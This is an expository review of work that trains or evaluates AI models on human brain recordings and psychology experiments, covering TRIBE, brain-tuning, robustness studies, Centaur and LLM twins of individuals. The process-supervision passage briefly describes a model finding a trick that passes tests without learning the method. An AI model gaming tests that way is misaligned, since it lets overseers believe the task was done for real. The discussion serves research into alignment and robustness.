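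This argument is strongest for processes that people can't describe. It is weaker for hidden motives, because a decoder needs labeled examples of them. Researchers might ask volunteers to lie, but lying on instruction may not look much like lying for personal gain. If they rely on what people report about their own motives, the decoder will learn from the same reports it was supposed to improve on. Cheaper measurements could also capture part of the hidden process. Eye movements show what a person considered before choosing, and response times are a clue to how difficult the choice was. To justify its cost, brain data would also have to add information beyond these measurements. Experiments with brain-tuning could test whether it does.

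The other situation is when devices become much cheaper or much better. Online behavior provides 10 bits per second at $15 an hour. To match that cost per bit, EEG at 1.31 bits per second would have to cost less than $2 an hour, including the participant's time, while an implant that decodes speech at 13.33 bits per second could cost $20 an hour. Mineault and colleagues think that functional ultrasound, which tracks blood flow, could improve greatly because experimenters have so far imaged only a tiny part of the volume it could cover. However, Schons notes that it works best with a probe in the skull. In a preprint that Mineault and colleagues cite, a thin film of electrodes on the brain's surface provided 45 bits per second of information about what was on a screen, but researchers had not yet tried it in humans.

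EEG could get below $2 an hour if people wore the device for their own reasons. Consumer headbands already work this way, since customers buy the hardware and don't have to be paid for their time. But collecting data this cheaply can easily compromise consent. Tom's Hardware reports that several companies were using recordings to develop AI models, although their privacy policies didn't initially make this clear.

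The supply is large, but much of it comes from people who are asleep. Ten million hours would contain about 5.9 gigabytes of information at 1.31 bits per second, which is a generous assumption because it is the rate for someone awake and spelling. That is 13 times the earlier figure for all the open archives of 2024, but less than a thousandth of the information in a large language model's training text. Sleeping people also make no moral judgments or plans that the headband could record, so these companies would have to persuade customers to wear the devices during the day.

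## Training AI models on human brain recordings

Most work that pairs AI models with human brain recordings uses fMRI, even though it costs several hundred dollars an hour. Some researchers leave the AI model unchanged and train a separate mapping to predict a person's brain activity from the model's internal activity. Others train the AI model itself on the recordings, which is called brain-tuning.

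### Predicting responses to films

The Algonauts Project holds a competition every two years for models that predict brain activity. In *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), the organizers asked for models that generalize well beyond the films they trained on. According to *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (2025), the training data came from four volunteers in the Courtois NeuroMod project, who had each watched 55 hours of *Friends* and 10 hours of films. The organizers divided each brain into 1,000 regions and withheld the responses to another season of *Friends* and to six unfamiliar films.

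d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, describe the winning entry from Meta, which beat 262 other teams. It starts with three existing AI models, one each for the transcript, the sound and the picture. Twice a second, TRIBE collects their internal activity, which reflects up to 1,024 preceding words and the last four seconds of video. A transformer then combines the three streams and relates each moment to those around it. Finally, a separate linear readout for each person turns the result into predicted activity in the 1,000 regions. The three original models stay frozen throughout, so TRIBE resembles a sensory twin whose core comes mostly from ordinary AI.

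The competition score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, averaged over all brain regions. TRIBE scored 0.32 on the new season of *Friends* and 0.21 on the unfamiliar films. Its scores on individual films ranged from 0.17 for a silent Charlie Chaplin film to 0.26 for *Pulp Fiction*. Each kind of input improved the predictions. In the team's own tests, TRIBE scored between 0.22 and 0.25 with only one kind and 0.31 with all three.

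These numbers look low partly because fMRI is noisy. TRIBE's correlation averaged 54 percent of the highest possible, as estimated from two films that the participants watched twice. The paper describes this as 54 percent of the explainable variance, but the share of variance is the square of that ratio, or about 30 percent.

Meta's next version is much larger. For *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) gathered over 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. They trained the model on about 450 hours from 25 people who had spent a long time in the scanner, and used the other 695 to test how well it handles new people. Each doubling of the training data raised accuracy by about the same amount, and accuracy had not leveled off at the largest amount they tested.

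TRIBE v2 predicted the average response of a group of new people, without any data from them, better than most of their own scans did. In the cleanest dataset, its correlation with the average was near 0.4, about twice that of the median person. This is a good result for a model of people in general but less impressive for a model of any one person, because an individual's scan differs from the average through both noise and real differences. After the team adjusted the model to each new person with at most an hour of data, its predictions for that person were two to four times as accurate as those of a linear model trained from scratch, though an hour is very little data for training from scratch.

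TRIBE v2 also reproduced the results of some classic experiments. For example, given pictures of faces, places and written words, it predicted activity in the brain regions known to respond to them. But *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that Meta's evaluation left out three of the most basic findings about the senses: the brain's maps of position in the visual field and of pitch, and its specialized response to motion. It is most doubtful that the model reproduces the map of position, because the original TRIBE saved memory by averaging the video model's features over the whole picture, which discards most information about where things are.

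A more basic limitation, which d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge, is that their model treats the brain as a passive observer, so it predicts how people respond to a film but not what they decide or do.

### Adapting the AI model

The best scores since then have come from letting the recordings change the AI model. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights W in place and trains a small correction to them:

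W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, B is 1,000 by 16, and A is 16 by 1,000, the correction has 32,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Training fewer numbers suits brain data, which is scarce compared with the size of the models.

| Model | New season of *Friends* | Unfamiliar films |
|---|---|---|
| TRIBE, average of 1,000 models | 0.320 | 0.215 |
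| Ying and colleagues, frozen AI model | 0.307 | 0.212 |
| Ying and colleagues, adapted with LoRA | 0.327 | 0.228 |
| Ying and colleagues, all weights trained | 0.326 | 0.225 |
| Ying and colleagues, 261 adapted models combined | 0.343 | 0.248 |

Adaptation helped all nine AI models that Ying and colleagues tried, the largest of which had 104 billion parameters. Training every weight worked no better than training only the small correction. In October 2026 the combined model led the public leaderboard. If the limit set by noise is similar to the one for TRIBE, the combined model explains roughly a third of the explainable variance in the familiar series.

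### The two main losses

Ying and colleagues wanted better predictions of brain activity. In brain-tuning for AI safety, the prediction is a means to a better AI model. One common method is to predict activity through a linear readout:

L = Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − W h(xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is a stimulus, such as a few seconds of speech, yᵢ is the recorded brain activity, h(xᵢ) is the AI model's internal state, and W is now the readout. TRIBE's training leaves h fixed, while brain-tuning adjusts h so that the internal state contains more of the information needed to predict yᵢ.

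The other common loss compares patterns of similarity:

L = Σ (Mᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)², summed over all pairs of stimuli

Mᵢⱼ is the similarity between the AI model's internal states for stimuli i and j, and Bᵢⱼ is the similarity between the brain's responses to them. For example, an image model that relies too much on backgrounds might give a cow on sand and a camel on sand a similarity of 0.8, while the brain responses have a similarity of 0.3. This pair adds (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25 to the loss, which pushes the model to represent the two animals less similarly. No readout is necessary, because the loss compares only the similarities between stimuli.

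The readout loss is easier to satisfy because a model can store the information that predicts the brain in one part of its internal state and use the rest for its original task. The similarity loss constrains the whole state it compares, but noise in the recordings distorts the target by making the brain's responses look less alike than they are. With either loss, researchers can keep training the model on its original task so it keeps its existing abilities.

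Mineault and colleagues see brain-tuning as a form of process supervision, which rewards a model for how it reaches an answer as well as for getting it right. Checking only final answers can't distinguish a model that has learned the method from one that has found a trick that works on the test. Brain activity reflects the steps a person takes to reach an answer, so training on it might discourage such tricks. Mineault and colleagues also suggest more ambitious versions, in which a language model would generate hidden "brain tokens" before its text, or a game-playing program would evaluate possible moves about as often as a human brain does.

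Current recordings are poorly suited to process supervision. A typical fMRI experiment takes one image every two seconds, so if a person reads two words a second, each image combines the responses to at least four words. Most participants are also just listening, reading or watching rather than solving problems or making choices, so the recordings contain little of the reasoning that process supervision is supposed to teach.

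### Speech models

The clearest gains have come from models that process speech. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) describes training three families of speech models to predict fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Afterward, the models more closely matched activity in brain regions involved in meaning and depended less on low-level features of the sound. They also improved on several other tasks, including speech recognition.

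That method tuned each model to one person. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) instead trained on several people together. It used brain recordings of eight people listening to autobiographical stories from the *Moth Radio Hour*, tuning on the three who had each listened for about 16 hours and testing on the other five. For each ten-second clip, the model predicted the first person's brain activity, then the second's and then the third's, updating its weights after each one. It used the same readout for all three. This worked better than predicting their average response or giving each person a separate readout.

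Moussa and Toneva tested the tuned model on five new people by freezing it and fitting a new linear readout to each person's recordings. Each person had listened for about 6.4 hours. The tuned model matched the original model's best result with about a fifth of that data, or roughly an hour and a quarter, while a model tuned to one person needed about twice as much. With all the data, alignment (the noise-corrected correlation with activity in language regions) was up to 50 percent higher than with the original model.

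With less than six hours of stories for tuning, the shared model did no better on new people than the models tuned to one person. With more, the single-person models stopped improving on new people, while the shared model kept improving. The shared model also improved predictions for 16 people from a separate dataset who had heard a different story. However, alignment with the auditory cortex fell slightly, perhaps because the larger language regions dominated the training.

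Moussa and Toneva also report gains on what they call semantic tasks, but the two tasks they tested are mostly about sound. In one, a simple classifier used the model's internal states to identify which of 39 speech sounds occurred in a clip. In the other, it identified which of three sets a recorded sentence came from, which differed in how their designers had chosen the mix of sounds. The tuned models never did worse than the originals and improved with more brain data. These results are good evidence that brain-tuning doesn't damage a speech model, but they are little help in judging whether the model understands more of what it hears.

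The results for text models are weaker. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and found better evidence that models come to resemble the brain through larger scale or training on several kinds of input than through brain-tuning. In one of the studies, tuning multilingual text models on brain data brought only small, inconsistent gains. Another, which used fMRI recorded while people made moral judgments, found no consistent benefit. Speech models may have more to gain because, before any tuning, they match the brain's language regions less well than text models do.

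### Making language models less brain-like

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested whether resembling the brain helps a language model by removing the resemblance and checking whether the model got worse. They used three small text models (BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model) and fMRI recordings of people reading either a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from the *Moth Radio Hour*.

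A readout tried to predict brain activity from each model's internal state. The readout learned in the ordinary way, but the researchers reversed the signal that it sent back to the language model, whose weights θ then changed according to

θ ← θ − η(a∇L_text − b∇L_brain)

L_text is the error in predicting words, L_brain is the readout's error, η is the step size, and a and b are positive weights. The minus sign before b makes the language model change so that the brain becomes harder to predict, while the first term preserves the model's ability to predict words. For comparison, other copies of the model went through the same procedure with the fMRI images in the wrong order. Those images no longer matched the text, so there was no real link between text and brain for the training to remove.

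Merlin and Toneva then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. Overall, the misaligned models did significantly worse than the comparison models. They also did worse in each of the five areas of language on average across all the experiments, but none of these differences was significant. The results were clearest for BERT. For GPT-2, the overall difference just missed significance with *Harry Potter* and was inconsistent with the *Moth* stories, where the training had removed less of the resemblance.

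Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for a model to keep its command of language, but a narrower interpretation fits the data equally well. Brain activity during reading depends on what the words mean and how they fit together. A model that suppresses everything useful for predicting that activity has to suppress some of its information about meaning and grammar, so it does worse on tests of both. This would happen even if brain recordings could teach the model nothing it had not already learned from text.

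For a more direct test, Merlin and Toneva tuned other copies toward the brain to see whether additional alignment helps. These copies beat the comparison models in every experiment, but the training procedure could explain part of the gap, because the comparison models had been through the reversed training, with shuffled data, and the brain-tuned ones had not. Compared with the original models, the brain-tuned ones did better in most experiments and worse in some. BERT, for example, improved significantly after tuning on the *Moth* stories, but did not improve significantly in any area of language after tuning on *Harry Potter*.

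### Robustness

Human and animal vision copes with the slight alterations that attackers use to fool neural networks, so researchers have tried to transfer some of that robustness to image models by training them on neural recordings as well as labels. Mineault and colleagues list four studies that improved accuracy on distorted or attacked images by between 9 and 37 percent. In one of them, recordings from only 188 neurons in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, improved accuracy under attack by up to 21 percent. The largest gain came from giving the network a fixed first stage modeled on the primary visual cortex (V1), rather than from training on recordings.

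Most of these studies compared their models with networks that had no defense. The standard defense is adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered by an attacker. Mineault and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation. They trained one small network to be robust and used it as a stand-in for the brain, because they could generate as much clean data from it as they wanted. They then trained student networks on either its labels alone or its labels and its internal similarity patterns. The attacker could change each number in an input by at most 0.16.

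| Training of the student | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and the teacher's internal patterns | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

With the smallest training set, copying the teacher's internal patterns provided about three-quarters of the benefit of adversarial training, although the student was never trained on an attacked example. But combining the two methods on that set added at most one percentage point to adversarial training alone, and Mineault and colleagues estimate that a developer could get the same improvement by roughly doubling the computing power. When they repeated the experiment with small photographs and added noise to the teacher's activity, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared.

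This last result is a serious obstacle because human recordings are very noisy. Mineault and colleagues suggest cleaning up the data with a sensory twin, since a good twin predicts a neuron's average response without the noise. They also recommend recording how brains respond to attacked images, which none of the earlier studies had done. The simulation is still an optimistic guide to what brain data could achieve, because the teacher was trained against the same kind of attack that the students faced.

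Later work gives little reason to expect that predicting brains well makes a network robust. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares vision models on 106 benchmarks of similarity to brains and human behavior. Neural similarity explained at most 13 percent of the differences in robustness, while performance on ordinary engineering tasks explained up to 27 percent against the weakest attacks. Training networks to be robust doesn't seem to make them more brain-like either. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports that nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar than ordinary ones to recorded activity in V4 and the inferior temporal cortex.

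Training a network to predict brain responses to ordinary images may leave its weak points largely unchanged, because prediction scores average over ordinary images, while an attacker looks for the few changes that affect a model most. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes models that predict brain responses equally well but are sensitive to almost completely different changes in the input. Adversarial training made the models' sensitivities more alike.

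### Where the gains come from

Brain-tuning could improve a model for reasons that have little to do with brains. It exposes the model to more audio or text, which might be enough to improve it. The recordings might also act as regularization by keeping the model from fitting its other training data too closely, as random noise sometimes can. Several experiments included controls to separate these explanations.

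| Control | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the same audio without brain data | Moussa and Toneva | No gain in brain alignment |
| Replace brain data with a language model's internal states | Moussa and Toneva | Smaller gain in alignment, equal gain on speech tasks |
| Shift the fMRI so that it no longer matches the film | Ying and colleagues | The gain in predicting fMRI disappears |
| Shuffle the recordings used to train image models | Earlier work cited by Ying and colleagues | Much of the reported benefit sometimes remains |

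The first and third controls show that the improvement in predicting brain activity depends on matching each moment of the stimulus with the right moment of the recording. Extra exposure and regularization don't explain the improvement, because neither would require this match. According to *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026), models tuned on fMRI also became better at predicting recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. These electrodes measure electrical activity directly instead of blood flow, so the models were not just learning the quirks of fMRI.

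The gains on other tasks are harder to attribute to the brain recordings. With enough data, Moussa and Toneva's brain-tuned models matched but did not beat models that had learned from a language model. Language models learn from text, which is behavioral data, so on these two tasks fMRI provided no visible advantage over a much cheaper source. The results with shuffled recordings suggest that regularization accounts for a good part of some published gains in robustness.

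Most of what AI models learn from brain recordings seems to be common to different people. Ying and colleagues adapted an AI model to three people, froze it and fitted only a new readout to a fourth. Predictions for the fourth person improved 97 percent as much as when that person's recordings had helped to adapt the model. A few well-recorded volunteers can therefore stand in for many in a model of people in general. But this also means that the adapted model has learned very little about what makes any of those volunteers different from the others.

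## Modeling people in general from psychology experiments

Psychology experiments are a much cheaper source of data about people than brain scans, and researchers often publish every choice their participants made. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., 2025) combined 160 experiments into a dataset called Psych-101 and used it to train Centaur, a language model that predicts what a participant will choose next. Centaur is a model of people in general. Psych-101 mostly leaves out details such as age and personality, so Centaur can tailor its predictions to an individual mainly by using what that person has already done in the experiment.

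### Building Centaur

Binz and colleagues rewrote each experiment by hand as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw, which button they pressed and what happened next. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, mostly in experiments on learning and decision-making.

One of these experiments, the two-step task, is central to the debate over Centaur. A participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one. On arrival, the participant picks one of two aliens, who may or may not hand over treasure. Suppose a ship flies to its less likely planet and the participant finds treasure there. Someone who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will take the same ship again, while someone who plans ahead will switch to the other ship, because it is more likely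 to fly to that planet. Some people use one strategy, some use the other, and many mix the two.

Centaur is based on Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta. Binz and colleagues left its weights unchanged and trained small low-rank corrections, the method that Ying and colleagues later used with brain data. The corrections added 0.15 percent to the number of weights. Binz and colleagues trained them only on errors in predicting human choices, so the model didn't learn to produce the instructions and other text describing the experiments. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor, and training for longer made the model overfit.

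The researchers scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

NLL = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(aₜ | xₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's choice on trial t, xₜ is the transcript up to that point, p is the probability the model gave that choice, and T is the number of choices. Suppose a participant can press one of two buttons, and the model gives the left one a probability of 80 percent. If the person presses left, the score for that trial is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. If they press right, it is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. A model that always gave each button 50 percent would score about 0.69. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes add the most to the score.

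### New people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, most designed for particular kinds of experiment. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. Its average NLL of 0.44 means it typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialized models.

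The researchers then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One was a two-step task with magic carpets instead of the spaceships in the training version. Another added a third option to a gambling task that had two options in the training data. A third tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
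|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, because some experiments offer more options or produce less predictable choices. Centaur also predicted people better than Llama did in six other kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games, although in one of them the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

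The comparison with specialized models is weaker evidence for Centaur than it looks, because Binz and colleagues gave each of those models a single set of parameters for everyone. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this puts the specialized models at a disadvantage, because psychologists normally fit them to each participant. Centaur can partly adapt to a person by using their earlier choices. In the task with a third option, the specialized model had learned its parameters from the two-option version and did only slightly better than random guessing, which would score about 1.10. The improvement over Llama is better evidence that Centaur learned something about people from training on experiments.

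Centaur's probabilities also helped predict how long people took to choose. People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain, so Binz and colleagues used the uncertainty in Centaur's and Llama's probabilities to predict nearly four million response times. Statistical models based on Centaur explained 87 percent of the variance, compared with 75 percent for those based on Llama. Both figures include adjustments for groups within the data, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

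### The match to brain activity

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur only on behavior, but they also tested whether its internal states could predict fMRI recordings. In the main test, 94 people each made 300 choices in a two-step task inside a scanner. A separate linear readout for each person and brain region predicted how activity changed during the task. Predictions from Centaur's internal states were better than those from Llama's at every layer, with a correlation that peaked at about 0.37. They were best for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand that participants used to press the buttons, so part of the match may come from predicting which button they would press.

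A second test used recordings of five people reading 1,000 short sentences. Centaur's correlation was on average only 0.007 higher than Llama's, and the difference was not significant at any single layer. This test was mainly a check that training on experiments had not damaged Llama's existing match with the brain's language regions.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that a match of this kind is easy to get. They asked ordinary language models to give a number for the activity in each of 14 brain regions during the two-step task. The resulting patterns had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 with real ones, but the prompt included an example pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that part of the agreement may come from reproducing it. Their test measured which regions were more active than others. A fixed pattern can do well on that,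 but it can't predict how activity within each region rose and fell, as Centaur had to.

### Predicting a choice and producing behavior

All of the NLL scores measure how well a model predicts one choice at a time. Before each choice, the model receives the person's real history up to that point, even if it predicted the last choice badly. To simulate behavior, the model has to make a choice itself, receive the result and continue from there. Psychologists call how well a model predicts its predictive performance, and how well it simulates its generative performance.

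For a perfect model the two would be equivalent. The probability of a whole sequence of choices is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(a₁, …, a_T) = p(a₁) × p(a₂ | a₁) × … × p(a_T | a₁, …, a_T₋₁)

If every step were right, the model would produce each sequence as often as people do. But any real model makes errors. When it runs alone, those errors become part of its history, as in the rollouts of an embodied twin, and can lead it into situations that no participant created.

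A model can also get a good predictive score despite a basic failure. Suppose a participant makes 100 choices between two slot machines and switches once, when the better machine becomes the worse one. A model that always assigns a 95 percent probability to repeating the last choice would have an NLL of about 0.08, which is excellent. But rewards have no effect on this model, so if it made its own choices instead of predicting the participant's, it would choose the worse machine about half the time.

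Namazova and colleagues used this kind of example to explain why they tested Centaur on its own. In one of their tasks, the first of two options paid off 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, and after 50 trials the odds were reversed. People normally switch within several trials. Centaur switched only weakly on average. In some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end, and in others it wavered between the two. A version of Llama without Centaur's training switched more clearly, even though it was worse at predicting choices. Those choices came from a simple learning program rather than from people, which makes this part of the comparison less direct.

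Their second task did use human data. Participants made four choices as instructed, then either one or six free choices. People who have six choices left tend to explore more at first, because they can still use what they learn, and then settle on the better option. Centaur did not explore more when it had more choices left, and it did not improve over the six choices as people did, although the experiment was in its training data. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made many more errors than people when the hidden rule changed, and sometimes abandoned a rule that was still working.

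Binz and colleagues had reported more encouraging results from running Centaur alone. In the task with one or six free choices, it earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In the two-step task, its simulated participants ranged from pure repeaters to pure planners, as real ones do. In a social game, Centaur, like people, predicted human players much better than artificial ones.

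These results don't necessarily contradict those of Namazova and colleagues, because a model can earn a similar total while improving at the wrong times. The test for similar rewards was also lenient, allowing a difference of three points, slightly more than the standard deviation of the human scores. So far, Centaur seems to reproduce some overall features of human behavior but can miss the specific effects that an experiment was designed to reveal. This is a serious limitation for emulation, because an emulated person would have to act without a real person supplying the previous moves.

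### Choice history and altered instructions

People often repeat themselves or alternate between options, whatever the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage over specialized models comes from predicting such habits. They found that Centaur could beat these models even with no task in the prompt. On some other tasks, it did worse than the specialized models when Xie and Zhu removed the participant's earlier choices.

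An analysis in the original Centaur paper supports the same conclusion. For two experiments, the researchers estimated how predictable people's choices were from the task alone, and Centaur exceeded that limit by using patterns in earlier choices. When it had to predict each choice separately, it only matched the specialized models.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to choose J every time, or removed everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two when it had only the sequence of choices. It always did best with the original text, so the text other than the choices does affect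 its predictions.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. The order to choose J is not a clear test, because Centaur's task is to predict what a participant will do, not to obey. The transcript still showed the participant pressing other buttons, so a human reader would also conclude that the participant was ignoring the order. The test with only the sequence of choices is stronger evidence that habits alone can produce a good score. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute thinks the study shifts the burden of proof without refuting the broader research program. Binz and colleagues did not respond to Live Science's questions before publication.

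Habits are relevant to a model of people in general because real people have them. But a model that relies on habits may miss how changing the task would change behavior.

### Models without special training

Da Pelo and colleagues also tested whether Centaur's training was necessary. They gave five ordinary language models instructions for the two-step task and a file describing what would happen on each trial. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, had an NLL of 0.54, and the other four scored between 0.55 and 0.58. Centaur had scored 0.51 on the magic-carpet version, and the specialized model 0.61.

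These numbers make the comparison look much more even than it was, because the file listed which choices would bring treasure on the current trial, and participants learned this only after choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed that information for two of the models, their scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss. The researchers also had to estimate the probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times, and they covered only 300 decisions, compared with about 9,700 in the Centaur test. The result gives little reason to think that an ordinary model could match Centaur with only the information participants had.

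### Fit and explanation

Even very accurate predictions may explain little about how people think, as *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues. The paper adds that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment can make it behave in highly implausible ways. Other critics point out that it can recall far more digits than people can. Da Pelo and colleagues note that in the two-step task, a person learns from each reward and can hold only a few items in working memory, while Centaur's weights stay fixed and it can refer back to the whole transcript.

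Such differences in mechanism are acceptable in a low-fidelity emulation unless a task depends on them, as the digit test does. A model's good fit to experiments that rarely strain memory is therefore weak evidence that it will fit experiments that strain it more.

Binz and colleagues see Centaur partly as a tool for finding explanations. They demonstrated this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They used a reasoning model to generate a candidate rule, in which people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A new rule that weighed both the number of positive ratings and the experts'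 reliability fit the data about as well as Centaur did and is easy to understand.

### Psych-201 and post-training

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) presents Psych-201, a larger dataset than Psych-101 that provides a broader test of generalization. Researchers responded to a public call by contributing data from many more experiments. Psych-201 contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people and includes more studies of language, children and people from different countries than Psych-101 did.

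On tasks outside its training data, Centaur fit human responses better by an average Cohen's d of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. Cohen's d is the difference between two models' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The improvement is modest, but it is hard to explain as memorization of the training experiments. It doesn't rule out Xie and Zhu's explanation, because habits such as repeating a choice could carry over to new tasks. Binz and colleagues presented the result as evidence about training methods, not as a reply to Centaur's critics.

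A base model learns only to predict text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images. Binz and colleagues mainly studied the effect of this post-training, comparing base and post-trained versions of three families of models with published weights: Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. In all three families, post-training made the models worse at predicting people. The average decline was d = 0.11 for training to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for images.

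The gap has grown in newer models. Base models in the Qwen family became better at predicting people with each generation, but the loss from training them to follow instructions increased:

| Generation | Average loss (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

One possible explanation is that post-trained models are too confident. Suppose 70 percent of people choose A. A model that gives A a probability of 70 percent has an average NLL of 0.61, while one that gives it 99 percent has an average NLL of 1.39, even though both rank A as the most likely answer. Overconfidence alone would leave the most likely answer unchanged, but the post-trained models also picked the person's actual response less often, so it can't be the only cause. The prompt format doesn't explain the gap either, since the models did even worse with the chat format that developers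 designed for them.

The loss occurred in every type of experiment but was largest in those on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human mistakes and mental shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then removes them. Centaur was also trained further after its base model had learned from text, but this training made predictions more accurate, so the effect of additional training depends on what it rewards.

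This adds some support to the worry that an embodied twin rewarded for success in a simulated world would become less like the person it was modeled on. The losses measured so far are small, but they come from models trained to be useful assistants, not from attempts to preserve a human likeness.

Most researchers who use language models as stand-ins for people choose post-trained ones because they are easier to prompt. The Psych-201 results suggest that the matching base model would usually predict people better. Adding personal details to the prompt barely changed how well either kind of model predicted an individual's responses.

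## How language models are made to answer as particular people

An LLM twin needs far more information about its source than the personal details that made little difference on Psych-201. Its makers usually start with a post-trained chat model and several thousand words from or about one person, such as an interview transcript, a long list of survey answers or an archive of messages. What the twin can reproduce depends on this material and on how the makers give it to the model.

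### Prompts, retrieval and fine-tuning

The simplest method is to put all the personal data in the prompt and tell the model to answer as that person would. Retrieval puts in only the parts that seem relevant to the question, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights. If D is the personal data, q the question, a the answer and θ the original weights, the answer comes from one of these distributions:

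full prompt: p(a | q, D; θ)

retrieval: p(a | q, R(D, q); θ)

fine-tuning: p(a | q; θ′)

R(D, q) is the part of the data D that the software selects for question q, and θ′ is the set of weights after further training on D.

With a full prompt, the model can look up anything the person said and combine it with general knowledge. If someone mentions being on disability for 17 years, it can infer that they have no supervisor at work. But the model also has knowledge the person lacks. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (*Twin-2K-500*, 2025) asked people and their simulated twins how many African countries belong to the United Nations, after mentioning another number that tends to sway people's guesses. Almost 99 percent of the twins gave the correct answer, 54.

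Retrieval is useful for archives that are too long or expensive to include in full. The software typically converts each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings have similar lists, then selects the ones closest to the question. This works well if one message contains the answer, but less well for a trait like generosity, which may be apparent only from hundreds of messages that never mention it. The software may also select a message expressing an opinion that the person has since abandoned. *CloneMem* (2026) tests whether memory systems can follow changes in someone's experiences, emotions and opinions through diaries, posts, messages and emails, and reports limitations in existing systems.

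Fine-tuning on a person's writing trains the model to predict their next word. Every sentence shows some of the person's style, so the model can learn favorite phrases and typical message lengths from a large archive. A fact that appears only once has little effect on the weights, so the model may later make up something more typical in its place.

### The Stanford interviews

The best-known LLM twins come from *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer held a two-hour voice conversation with each participant. Its script came from the American Voices Project, an existing research program, and began by asking for the person's life story before moving on to family, work, health, money, religion and politics. The interviewer also made up about 82 follow-up questions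 per person. Each participant's answers totaled 6,491 words on average.

The twins were originally prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each prompt contained the full transcript and short notes on the person that GPT-4o had written from the perspective of various social sciences. The model reasoned through the possible answers before choosing one. In November 2026 Park and colleagues reran the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and dropped the notes and the reasoning instructions, which no longer made a difference.

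Participants also completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of people's backgrounds and opinions, along with a personality questionnaire and five economic games for real money. They did all of these again two weeks later, because people don't always repeat their own answers and it would be unfair to expect a twin to be more consistent than its source. The researchers used the retest to calculate normalized accuracy:

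normalized accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's accuracy in repeating their own answers

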